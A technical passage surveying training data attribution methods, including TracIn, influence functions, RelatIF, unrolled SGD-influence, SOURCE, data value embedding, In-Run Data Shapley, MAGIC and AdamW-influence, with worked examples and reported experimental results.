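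Using only the final checkpoint loses more. At θ = 0.861 the model has almost reached 1, so the gradient on that example has shrunk from −1 to −0.139. Its share of the total credit drops from 13% to 2%, even though the training step on it helped the query just as much. A score from one checkpoint estimates how another training step on the example would affect the query at that point. Pruthi and colleagues accept this as an alternative reading of TracInCP, which also allows scoring examples that were never in the training set.

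TracInCP, the checkpoint version, improves on the ideal score in one respect, because it evaluates all examples at the same parameters and so always gives two identical examples the same score. The ideal score also depends on when the model trains on an example. If the same model trains on 6, 2 and 1 instead, in that order, the ideal score of the 1 falls from 0.395 to 0.084 just because it comes last.

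TracInCP also takes much less computation than tracing every training step. In their main experiment, Pruthi and colleagues trained for 270 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 1,000, which is 13,500 steps. TracInCP used a checkpoint from every 30th pass, so it needed gradients at only nine checkpoints.

### What the tests measured

Pruthi and colleagues tested the first-order approximation on an MNIST network with three hidden layers and 240,000 parameters. For 100 test images, the predicted change in loss at each training step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change, so the formula describes single steps well. But the test used whole batches, and it doesn't show whether the formula assigns the right share of that change to each example in a batch or what would happen if an example were missing.

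TracInCP's scores agreed better with the scores from following every step when it used one checkpoint from the middle of training than when it used only the last checkpoint. Adding more checkpoints improved the agreement.

The main comparison with other methods was a search for wrong labels in CIFAR-10. Pruthi and colleagues first trained a ResNet-56 on the correct data. For 10% of the training images, they replaced the label with the wrong class to which this model gave the highest probability. They then retrained on the altered data and ranked each image by its influence on itself. The first 20% of TracInCP's ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. The first 20% of the rankings from influence functions and from representer points, a method based on the last layer's activations, contained less than 50% of them.

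All three methods used only the last layer, because inverting the Hessian of the whole network would have taken too much compute. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well influence functions would do with all the layers. On the smaller MNIST network, where Pruthi and colleagues could include all the parameters, TracIn again found more of the wrong labels, though they warn that their estimate of the inverse Hessian sometimes failed to converge.

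Finding wrong labels is also a limited test of influence, because it doesn't test scores between two different images. Each image is scored against itself, so the dot product is the squared length of one gradient, and TracInCP's ranking depends only on the length of each image's gradient at the nine checkpoints. The test also favours methods that use earlier checkpoints. By the end of training, the network had fitted 99.6% of the training labels, including most of the wrong ones, so a mislabelled image no longer stood out by its loss.

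In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) prefer to test influence scores by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining, because this corresponds more directly to influence. Pruthi and colleagues didn't remove examples in either of their tests. The comparison with TRAK did use retraining, and TracIn's LDS was low there.

### Checkpoints and optimizers

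Pruthi and colleagues recommend using checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, with more of them where it falls faster. The loss fluctuates at the very start of training, and after convergence the gradients are so small that further checkpoints add little. The ranking of examples also varies between checkpoints. On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked examples from the 30th pass included more mislabelled deer and frogs, while those from the 150th included more trucks, probably because the network learns some classes earlier than others.

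In practice, people often use very few checkpoints. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that keeps three, chosen where the validation loss has dropped substantially, and takes gradients only from the final layer. Barez and colleagues caution that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. Weighting checkpoints by learning rate seems to matter less, since weighting them all equally gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

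The formula also assumes plain gradient descent. With momentum, each step includes part of the previous steps, so the drop in loss comes partly from earlier batches. Adam rescales every parameter's step, which changes the formula further. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) treats Adam-adjusted gradients as a separate variant. Pruthi and colleagues say one could redo the derivation for other optimizers, but they expect the checkpoint formula to stay the same.

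### Which layers to use

The last layer is a popular choice because it is small and the dot product of two of its gradients is easy to compute. For a fully connected layer, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input and the loss gradient at the layer's output. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore the dot product of the two inputs times the dot product of the two output gradients. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, computing it this way takes about 3,000 multiplications instead of two million.

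Yeh and colleagues argue that influence scores computed from the last layer are misleading for text. By that layer, the network has turned its input into features that most examples share, so even unrelated examples have similar gradients. Many examples then push the same parameters strongly in opposite directions. These pushes largely cancel, so the parameters barely move, but each example still gets a large score. Yeh and colleagues call this the cancellation effect.

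The effect is easiest to see in biases, the constants a network adds to its sums. Yeh and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to sort news stories by topic, with 102 biases among more than 21,000 parameters, not counting word embeddings. The biases' gradients were about as large in total as those of all the other parameters, but the biases changed only about a sixth as much. Leaving them out of the dot product made the scores considerably better at finding stories whose removal changed a prediction.

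They then computed TracIn scores from one layer at a time. For each query, they removed the top proponents (examples that lowered its loss) or the top opponents (examples that raised it), retrained the model, and measured the average change in the output for the correct class. That output should fall when proponents are removed and rise when opponents are removed.

| Layer | Average cosine between gradients of two examples | Change without proponents | Change without opponents |
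|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 0.035 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last | 0.23 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | – | −0.065 | 0.046 |

With the last layer, removing the supposed opponents made the predictions worse. The first layer did about as well as all the layers together.

The TracIn-WE method therefore uses only the word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the network's input. A word's embedding has a nonzero gradient only for texts that contain the word, so the score is a sum over the words that two texts share. The score also depends on context, because the gradients pass back through all the higher layers. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the shared word "not" contributed 0.34 to the score between "I do not like him" and "I do not like to read", but −0.05 to the score between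 "I do not like him" and a sentence containing "not only". Texts with no ordinary words in common can still influence each other through the markers that begin and end every input.

Yeh and colleagues tested this on BERT, fine-tuned on 50,000 online comments to recognise toxic ones. For each query, they removed 10 to 100 comments and retrained the model ten times for each number removed. Removing the top proponents chosen by TracIn-WE lowered the output for the correct class by 0.100 on average, compared with 0.013 for last-layer TracIn. A score based on word overlap instead of embedding gradients gave a drop of 0.067, so shared words explained much, but not all, of the gain over the last layer. Yeh and colleagues note that their findings about the last layer may not hold for models that generate text.

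Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute the explanation and part of the result. They added wrong labels to eight language-understanding data sets and fine-tuned four models, the largest being Mistral 7B. They then removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores and fine-tuned again. The amount of gradient cancellation in a layer hardly predicted how useful the layer's scores were, with correlations between -0.4 and 0.4. For TracIn, word embeddings worked best on the smallest model, RoBERTa-Large, but early and middle attention layers generally did better on the larger ones. On Llama-3.2 1B, no method did better than removing examples at random.

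Yeh and colleagues removed a few examples to change one prediction, while Vitel and Chhabra removed many to improve overall accuracy, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Vitel and Chhabra also found that the last layer was usually the worst when they averaged scores over all the validation examples. But that changed when they combined rankings by voting, where each validation example gives the most votes for removal to the training example with the lowest score, one fewer to the next, and so on. On Mistral 7B, voting moved last-layer TracIn from 12th place among the configurations to joint first. The last layer may therefore do badly partly because a few huge scores dominate the average.

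There is still no agreement on which layers to use. *Influcoder* (2026) excludes the output layer and the word embeddings as too noisy, while *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the influence signal is concentrated in the output layer.

### Why a few examples top every list

A dot product is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 1) and two training examples have gradients of (8, −6) and (0.5, 0.5). The first example's dot product with the query's gradient is 2 and the second's is only 1, although the second gradient points in the same direction as the query's and the first is almost perpendicular to it. The first dot product is larger because the first gradient is about 14 times as long as the second.

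Long gradients usually come from examples that the model gets wrong, so the same outliers can rank at the top for very different queries. Pruthi and colleagues had this problem when they used TracIn on a model that sorts Wikipedia articles into 14 categories. The results for the article on Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, showed a clear pattern only after they filtered out misclassified training articles. The top three opponents were then training articles about a poet and a singer who had also been politicians, and a musician whose father was a politician, all labelled as artists.

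Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured the overlap for influence functions, which have the same weakness. Across 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, only 2,279 different training images ranked as the most influential. The model gave the correct class of these training images an average probability of just 0.43.

The reverse problem is that examples the model has learned well look unimportant. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call this the low-loss penalty. They trained networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified new zeros almost at random, while networks trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane, so the 150 images were clearly responsible.

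Even so, none of the standard methods consistently put the zeros among the five most influential images for a new zero. The networks had learned the zeros so quickly that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude below the loss on the photographs. TracInCP did best, since it includes checkpoints from before the networks had fully learned the zeros. It also did much better than TracIn computed from the actual training steps. Within a single pass through the data, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude, so a zero's step-by-step score depended heavily on when its batch came up.

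In language models, the penalty also applies to individual tokens, the words or word pieces that a model predicts. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that each token's gradient contains the same factor 1 − p as TRAK's formula, where p is the token's predicted probability. Once the model has learned a fact, the tokens that state it can therefore contribute almost nothing to a document's gradient.

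Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters on 50 invented facts, each stated in 50 documents, and added distracting documents that resembled the queries. They measured what share of a fact's 50 documents ranked among the 50 with the highest scores. With plain gradient dot products, the share was 1%. Switching to log-odds gradients, which lack this factor, raised it to 35%. Averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document as well raised it to 100%.

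### Dividing by the gradient's length

The simplest remedy is to replace the dot product with the cosine. Hammoudeh and Lowd's renormalised version of TracInCP, called GAS, is

GAS(z, q) = Σ ηᵢ cos(∇L(z, θᵢ), ∇L(q, θᵢ)), summed over the checkpoints i

Dividing by the length of the training gradient removes the low-loss penalty. Dividing by the length of the query's gradient prevents a checkpoint where the query's loss was high from dominating the sum, though it doesn't change the ranking at any one checkpoint. In the experiment with the zeros, renormalising improved every method, by a factor of up to 25 on a standard measure of ranking quality. GAS was the most accurate method.

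One can also normalise each layer's gradient separately. In one of Hammoudeh and Lowd's networks, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length, so the other layers hardly affected the cosine. They also tested the rankings on ordinary CIFAR-10 data by removing the top-ranked images and retraining 20 times. The renormalised rankings were at least as good as the originals at finding images whose removal made the model misclassify the query.

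RelatIF applies a similar correction to influence functions, but Barshan and colleagues derive it from a constraint. They look for the training example that could change the query's loss most if reweighting it may move the parameters by no more than a fixed distance δ. Changing the weight of z by ε moves the parameters by ε‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)‖, so the largest allowed ε is δ divided by ‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)‖. The effect on the query is proportional to ε, which gives the score

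(influence score of z on q) / ‖H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)‖

A second version instead limits the expected squared change in the model's losses and divides the influence by the square root of z's influence on itself. Without the Hessian, both versions rank examples by the cosine between gradients, so *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes gradient cosine as RelatIF without curvature.

On CIFAR-10, the first version of RelatIF found 8,264 different top images for the 10,000 queries, and the model gave the correct classes of those images an average probability of 0.92. The results also look more relevant. One example used a network that guesses which language a surname comes from. For the Russian name Vasyukov, influence functions returned Russian names that the network had mistaken for Japanese, such as Tokovoi and Bakai, while RelatIF returned Gasyukov and Tsayukov.

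### What normalising costs

A normalised score no longer estimates how much an example changed the query's loss. With the training examples 1, 2 and 6 and the query 4, all the gradients at θ = 0.861 point the same way, so every cosine is 1. Example 6 lowered the query's loss five times as much as example 1, but their normalised scores are equal. The scores also no longer add up to the total drop in loss. And since every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself, normalised self-influence is the same for all examples and can't be used to find wrong labels.

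Barshan and colleagues compared influence functions with RelatIF by removing the top training example each method chose for each of 100 MNIST queries and retraining a logistic regression. The query's loss changed by 0.0106 on average with influence functions and by 0.0084 with RelatIF, a gap well within measurement error. But removing the examples chosen by influence functions had 11 times as large an effect on the losses of the whole training set. RelatIF is therefore better for finding examples specific to one prediction. If the aim is to find whatever changed the prediction most, an outlier that affects everything may be the right answer, and Hammoudeh and Lowd stress in their survey that large gradients do have a large effect on training.

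Normalising also doesn't guarantee that the top examples are specific to the query. *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) points out that a training example can score highly for every query because its gradient, whatever its length, lies close to the average direction of the queries' gradients.

In language models, that shared direction may reflect format more than content. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared gradients after rewriting the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false and multiple choice. After correcting for noise, the cosine similarity was about 0.4 between different benchmarks with the same type of answer and about 0 between versions of the same benchmark with different types.

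The same bias appears in fine-tuning data selected by LESS, a method based on TracIn. LESS uses cosines so that answer length doesn't decide an example's rank. When the target was a multiple-choice test, single-letter answers were 3.7 times as common in its selection as in the pool it drew from. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that examples in the right format often improve a model's test results. Such examples can have real influence on the answers, even if they teach the model nothing about the subject.

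## What do checkpoints miss, and does following the whole training run recover it?

TracIn's score measures how much a training example changed the query's loss when the model trained on it, but not how much of that change lasted until the end of training. Suppose the one-parameter model, with half the squared distance as its loss, starts at θ = 0 and trains on two copies of the example 4 with a learning rate of 0.5. The steps move θ to 2 and then to 3, and the loss on the query 4 falls from 8 to 2 and then to 0.5. TracIn's ideal score is 6 for the first copy and 1.5 for the second. But if training had skipped either copy, it would have ended at θ = 2 with a loss of 2, so each copy lowered the final loss by only 1.5. Without the first copy, the second would have made most of the same progress.

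Later steps can also amplify a change. Where the loss curves downwards, gradient descent pushes two slightly different models further apart. Adding more checkpoints doesn't help with either problem, because each dot product still uses gradients from a single point in training.

### Following a change to the end of training

In *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) compare the actual training run with one that skips the example z at step s. Everything else stays the same, including the starting parameters and the order of the batches. They call the difference in the parameters SGD-influence. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, which is gradient descent on small random batches.

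Let θ′ be the parameters of the run without z, and let δₜ = θ′ₜ − θₜ. If the batch contains b examples, the two runs differ right after step s by

δₛ₊₁ = (ηₛ/b) ∇L(z, θₛ)

From then on, both runs use the same batches, but their gradients differ because their parameters do. To first order, the gradients differ by Hₜδₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the average loss on the batch at step t. Each later step therefore changes the difference to

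δₜ₊₁ ≈ δₜ − ηₜHₜδₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) δₜ

Applying this to all the remaining steps gives the difference at the end of training:

δ_T ≈ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁) (ηₛ/b) ∇L(z, θₛ)

The influence score is the dot product of δ_T with the gradient of the query's loss at the final parameters, ∇L(q, θ_T). If training uses z several times, the contributions from each use add up.

TracIn leaves out the factors I − ηₜHₜ. With a learning rate of 0.1, a change in a direction with curvature 1 shrinks by 10% at every step, so almost nothing is left after 100 steps. In a direction with curvature 0.01, about 90% of the change is left after 100 steps. If the curvature is −0.5, the change grows by 5% per step and is about 130 times its original size after 100 steps.

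In the earlier TracIn example, the model started at θ = 0 and trained on 1, 2 and 6 with a learning rate of 0.1, and the query was 4. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so each later step multiplies an earlier change in θ by 0.9.

| Training example | TracIn's first-order score | Unrolled score | True effect of skipping the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.254 | 0.258 |
| 2 | 0.741 | 0.537 | 0.551 |
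| 6 | 2.118 | 1.792 | 1.955 |

TracIn's score for the 1 is more than 50% too high, because two later steps shrink its effect and the query's loss is less steep by the end. The unrolled scores give the exact shift in θ here, since the curvature never changes. Their remaining error comes from treating the query's loss as a straight line.

Hara and colleagues compute the scores by going backwards through the run. They start with a vector u equal to the query's gradient at the end of training. At each step, the dot product of u with (ηₜ/b)∇L(z, θₜ) gives the contribution of each example z in that step's batch. They then replace u with u − ηₜHₜu, which takes one Hessian-vector product, and move to the previous step.

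One backward pass scores every training example for one query and takes roughly as much computation as training. The bigger obstacle is storage, because the method needs the parameters from every step. Storing a billion parameters at four bytes each for 100,000 steps takes 400 terabytes. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that, as of 2024, the largest model anyone had applied exact unrolling to had 300,000 parameters.

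Hara and colleagues tested the method on training sets of only 200 examples so they could retrain without each example in turn. For a small neural network, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between estimated and true effects was 0.75 on census data and 0.45 on both newsgroup posts and MNIST digits. For influence functions, it was 0.54, 0.37 and 0.27 respectively.

They also used the scores to clean the training sets of larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which significantly lowered the error on test images. Retracing only the last of 20 passes through the data worked about as well as retracing all of them. But the main experiment also removed the chosen images from only the last pass, so it gives little evidence about whether earlier passes matter.

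### TracIn and influence functions as special cases

If every Hessian in the product is set to zero, each factor becomes I and the score is

Σ (ηₜ/b) ∇L(q, θ_T)·∇L(z, θₜ), summed over the steps t that used z

This is the same as TracIn's first-order score, except that TracIn takes the query's gradient at step t instead of at the end. A method called Hydra makes this simplification. In a test on small pictures of clothing, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* found that good scores depended on approximating the Hessian accurately.

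Influence functions keep the product but hold everything in it fixed. Suppose the parameters stay at a minimum θ̂ for K steps, with a constant learning rate η and Hessian H. A random batch contains z with probability b/n, so z contributes (η/n)∇L(z, θ̂) per step on average. Later steps then multiply each contribution by I − ηH once per step, which gives a total shift of

(η/n) [I + (I − ηH) + … + (I − ηH)ᴷ⁻¹] ∇L(z, θ̂) = (1/n) [I − (I − ηH)ᴷ] H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

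As K grows, (I − ηH)ᴷ goes to zero, leaving (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), the shift that influence functions predict. The sum is also the series that LiSSA uses, with the Hessian scaled by η, so LiSSA in effect unrolls a hypothetical training run that stays at the final parameters.

The sum converges only if 1 − ησ lies between −1 and 1 for every eigenvalue σ of H, so every curvature must be above 0 and below 2/η. In a flat direction, the contributions add up without limit. With negative curvature they grow exponentially, and with curvature above 2/η they grow while alternating in sign.

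Training stops after a finite number of steps, so the sum is finite in every direction. In a direction with curvature σ, after K steps at learning rate η, it is approximately (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* shows that this behaves much like 1/(σ + λ), the formula for a damped influence function, with λ = 1/(ηK). With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, λ is 0.1.

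| Curvature σ | Influence function, 1/σ | 100 steps of training | Damped influence function, 1/(σ + 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Damping, which began as a numerical fix, therefore also reflects the limited length of training. In a nearly flat direction, the parameters would need thousands of steps to reach their new minimum, and training stops long before that. Unrolling also gets the sign right when the curvature is negative. For a curvature of −0.1, unrolling gives a factor of 17.2 after 100 steps, while 1/σ is −10.

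### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

Gradients and curvature change a lot over a whole training run, but treating them as constant is more reasonable for part of one. The method SOURCE, from the same paper, divides training into segments and estimates an average Hessian and an average gradient for each from a few checkpoints. For segment ℓ, with Kℓ steps and an average learning rate of ηℓ, the example's contribution at the end of the segment is

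rℓ = (1/n) [I − exp(−ηℓKℓHℓ)] Hℓ⁻¹ ḡℓ

where ḡℓ is the average gradient of z. Each later segment then multiplies that contribution by Sℓ = exp(−ηℓKℓHℓ). With three segments, the total shift is r₃ + S₃r₂ + S₃S₂r₁.

The experiments used six checkpoints in three segments. This takes six times as much computation as influence functions with the same Hessian approximation. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes three times as much as influence functions. The models ranged from 560,000 parameters to 120 million (GPT-2).

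With checkpoints from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TRAK, TracIn and influence functions on every task where the paper compared them. With each method's scores averaged over ten runs, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions are wrong. In one experiment, the researchers corrupted part of the data and stopped training after three passes. Influence functions then did worse than TracIn, although they had done better on fully trained models. In another, the researchers trained networks on one set of images and then a second, and asked how the first set had affected the final model. Influence functions have to treat the two sets as one, while SOURCE can score the first stage separately and follow its effect through the second. SOURCE usually beat the other methods even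 when it used one training run and they used ten.

SOURCE averages over the possible orders of the batches within a segment, so it doesn't require a record of when training used each example. But it can't capture the effects of that order, so two copies of a document in the same segment always get the same score.

### Data value embedding: one backward pass for all queries

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, argue that the order of training examples matters for language models, which are often trained on each document only once. Like Hara and colleagues, they estimate the effect of removing an example from one step while keeping the rest of the run unchanged. They call this effect trajectory-specific leave-one-out.

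Hara and colleagues' method requires a new backward pass for every query. But the shift δ_T doesn't depend on the query, so we can compute it once per training example and store it. This stored vector is the example's data value embedding, and its dot product with a query's final gradient gives the score.

To compute the embeddings, the method replaces each batch's Hessian with the sum of g gᵀ over the batch, where g is an example's gradient. This is a form of the Gauss-Newton approximation. The embedding e(z) of an example used at step s is then

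e(z) = ηₛ [∇L(z, θₛ) − Σ (∇L(z′, θₜ)·∇L(z, θₛ)) e(z′)], summed over all examples z′ used at later steps t

with the division by the batch size included in the learning rate. The formula shows how later data erases earlier influence. If an early document explains quantum computing and similar documents follow, their gradients have large dot products with its gradient, and the sum removes much of its embedding. If it remains one of the few documents on the subject, it keeps its influence.

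Data value embedding records compressed gradients during training and works backwards through them afterwards. Wang, Song and colleagues compared its speed and storage with those of LoGra, an efficient version of influence functions, on a language model with 410 million parameters. Data value embedding processed 668 training examples per second and LoGra 42, and both stored about 170 gigabytes. Most of the speedup comes from having recorded the gradients in advance, and the method doesn't help someone who has only a finished model.

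The embeddings suggest that influence varies consistently over training. Documents from the brief warm-up had very high scores. Scores then dropped sharply and rose again towards the end. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute the early peak to large gradients at the start, followed by much smaller ones that erase little of their effect. Documents from the long middle period had smaller effects to begin with, and many later steps erased those effects.

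They tested this pattern with a separate method, which selects training examples whose gradients closely match those of a validation set. Selecting data only in the early and late periods, which together make up less than half of the run, improved the model about as much as selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first 4% of the run gave about half of the improvement.

This is useful indirect evidence, but the direct test of accuracy was much smaller. It used a small network trained on MNIST with plain SGD, where the method's scores correlated well with the results of retraining and those from influence functions correlated very weakly. The language model was trained with a different optimizer, but the method treated it as if it had been trained with SGD.

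### In-Run Data Shapley: dividing each step fairly

TracIn's ideal score doesn't specify how to divide a drop in loss among the examples in a batch. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) divides it using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The rule adds the members of a group one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages each member's contribution over all possible orders.

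In the earlier batch of 2 and 6, the 2 lowers the query's loss by 3.5 if it comes first and by 0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The 6 lowers the loss by 7.5 if it comes first and by 4.5 if it comes second, so its value is 6. The two values add up to the true drop of 8.

Trying every order would take far too much computation for a real batch, but a second-order Taylor approximation gives a direct formula. With the batch size again included in the learning rate, the score of z at step t is

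ηₜ ∇L(q, θₜ)·∇L(z, θₜ) − (ηₜ²/2) ∇L(z, θₜ)ᵀ H_q Σ ∇L(z′, θₜ), summed over all examples z′ in the batch

where H_q is the Hessian of the query's loss. The first part is TracIn's first-order score, which was 4 for the 2 and 12 for the 6. The other part subtracts 2 and 6, which gives the correct values of 2 and 6. It lowers the scores of examples that push the parameters the same way as the rest of the batch.

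On GPT-2, the first-order formula was usually within 10% of the true change in loss at a step, and the second-order formula was within 4%. The first-order version added almost nothing to the training time because it reuses quantities that training already computes. The second-order version roughly doubled the training time.

The scores were useful for cleaning data. About 16% of the texts in a sample of the Pile, a large public training corpus, had negative scores. With these texts removed, GPT-2 reached the same test loss in around 25% fewer training steps. For new stories on topics similar to a Wikipedia passage about a musician, the method ranked that passage about 142nd out of 320,000 training texts, while keyword search ranked it about 20,900th.

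However, In-Run Data Shapley doesn't account for how a change at one step affects later steps. It uses the parameters of the actual run, even when estimating what would have happened with only part of a batch. In the opening example with two copies of the 4, each batch has one member, so the Shapley values are still 6 and 1.5. The method also needs the queries in advance, so it can't be applied to new ones after training. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) adds that the original version applies only to SGD and does not extend directly to Adam.

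### MAGIC: the exact derivative

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) avoids these approximations by computing the exact derivative of the query's final loss with respect to each training example's weight. For plain SGD, Hara and colleagues' formula gives the same derivative if it uses the true Hessians. MAGIC also covers optimizers such as Adam by treating their internal averages as part of the state that each step updates.

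It solves the storage problem by saving only a few states and recomputing the others as it works backwards through training. For T training steps, this takes on the order of T log T extra steps but only about log T saved states. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For a small CIFAR-10 network, that was 15 minutes on one graphics processor, much less than TRAK needed. But MAGIC's compute grows in proportion to the number of queries, so a thousand queries would take as much compute as several thousand training runs.

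The run must also be repeatable, with the starting parameters and batch order fixed. Ilyas and Engstrom call the resulting task single-model attribution, because the goal is to predict how this particular model would have turned out with different data.

To test MAGIC, they removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with everything else fixed, and compared the results with the predictions. On CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the better of TRAK and influence functions. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, by training small added matrices (LoRA) on about 300,000 instructions and answers. There, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions also had the right size, which the LDS doesn't test. The predictions became less accurate when they removed more of the data, up to 20%, as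 one would expect from a first-order approximation.

These results show that adding up one score per example can work very well for small removals, even in a deep network. Methods that use less compute must therefore score low largely because they estimate the derivative poorly. The results also qualify the finding by Schioppa and colleagues that influence predictions fail after a few steps of further training, since a first-order prediction can stay accurate for a whole run if it accounts for every step.

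The comparison somewhat overstates the difference. TRAK is designed to predict the average of many runs, but here it was tested on the peculiarities of a single run. Ilyas and Engstrom also chose smooth training setups, in which a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard setups are not smooth, and then even the exact derivative is a poor guide to the effect of removing an example. To make training smoother for Gemma-2B, they added a small constant inside a square root in Adam's formula. Another remedy is to treat the model after the first few hundred steps as the starting point, but this leaves the data from those steps without scores.

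### Matching the optimizer

*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of error in the less compute-intensive methods for following a training run. Configuration errors arise when the formula doesn't match how training worked, for example because it assumes a different optimizer or learning rate. Algorithm errors come from approximations such as Taylor's formula. System errors include rounding and slight random differences between runs on a graphics processor. They also affect retraining, and they turned out to be small.

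Data value embedding's main configuration error is that it assumes SGD, while developers train nearly all modern language models with AdamW. For each parameter, AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient, m, and of its square, v. It moves the parameter by −ηm/√v, apart from weight decay and a small constant in the denominator.

The SGD formula can be very inaccurate for AdamW even over one step. On the first step of training, after a standard correction, m equals the gradient and v equals its square, so each parameter moves by η whatever the size of its gradient. In the batch of 2 and 6 at θ = 0, the average gradient is −4. Leaving out the 6 changes it to −1, but AdamW raises θ by η in both cases, while the SGD formula predicts a difference of 3η. Leaving out the 6 also changes m and v, which affects later steps.

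Deng and colleagues therefore follow changes in m, v and the parameters together. Their method, AdamW-influence, takes about three times as much memory and computation as the SGD version. It can't compress gradients by random projection because v rescales each parameter separately. Instead, it works with random subsets of the parameters and averages the results.

The accuracy test compares the estimates with the true effect of removing one example from one training step and rerunning the rest unchanged. It covers 50 examples per language model and 200 per image classifier. The table shows the rank correlations between estimated and true effects for models trained with AdamW.

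| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

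Matching the formula to the optimizer helped in every case. For small MNIST networks trained with SGD instead, the SGD formula did better, with a correlation of 0.707 against 0.047 in one setting. The gain therefore comes from the match, not from one formula being better in general.

But the correlations also depend heavily on the learning rate, and 0.276 is too low to rely on for individual examples. The runs were short, too. The Llama model trained for only 64 steps, on 512 examples in batches of eight.

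### Why the error grows

At every step, the method assumes that the run without the example has the same curvature as the original run. This assumption is accurate only while the two runs stay close. A higher learning rate makes each step longer, so the runs separate more and each step adds a larger error. These errors accumulate over all the steps after the one that used the example.

Both effects appeared in the experiments. On MNIST, the scores ranked examples from the last few steps almost perfectly at every learning rate and got worse for earlier ones. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, doubling the number of training examples, and therefore steps, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At 10⁻⁵, it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

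The theory is less settled. Hara and colleagues proved a bound on the error for non-convex losses that grows exponentially with the square root of the number of training steps. Wang, Song and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't grow with the length of training, but it requires the learning rate to decrease as training proceeds.

Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the first-order approximation, but MAGIC's results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation. MAGIC also uses a first-order approximation, and it predicted the effects of small removals almost perfectly for GPT-2 with a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴, eight times the highest that Deng and colleagues tried on that model. AdamW-influence also replaces the Hessian with a Gauss-Newton approximation, and for language models it uses only some of the parameters. These shortcuts may cause part of the error,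 but the two experiments are hard to compare because MAGIC used a smoother training setup and removed whole groups.

Deng and colleagues also derived a rough estimate of each example's error that requires no retraining. For parameter i, step t adds an error of about

ηₜ (‖δₜ‖²/√vₜᵢ + [Hₜδₜ]ᵢ²/vₜᵢ)

where δₜ is the predicted difference between the two runs. The first term is there because the curvature changes as the parameters move, and the other because AdamW's division by √v is not linear. Doubling δₜ quadruples both. Adding up these errors over the remaining steps takes one extra Hessian-vector product per step.

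On two MNIST networks, the rank correlation between this estimate and the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. The estimate can help identify less reliable scores, but it doesn't correct them. Part of the correlation may arise because examples with large effects also have large errors.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

For choosing training data, it may be enough to follow an example's effect for a short time. Deng and colleagues score each candidate example by its predicted effect on the validation loss K steps later. At every step, they draw a batch of candidates, keep those with the best scores and train on them. With K = 0, the score includes only the immediate effect, as in TracIn. The alternative is to score all the data after a complete training run and then train again on the best examples.

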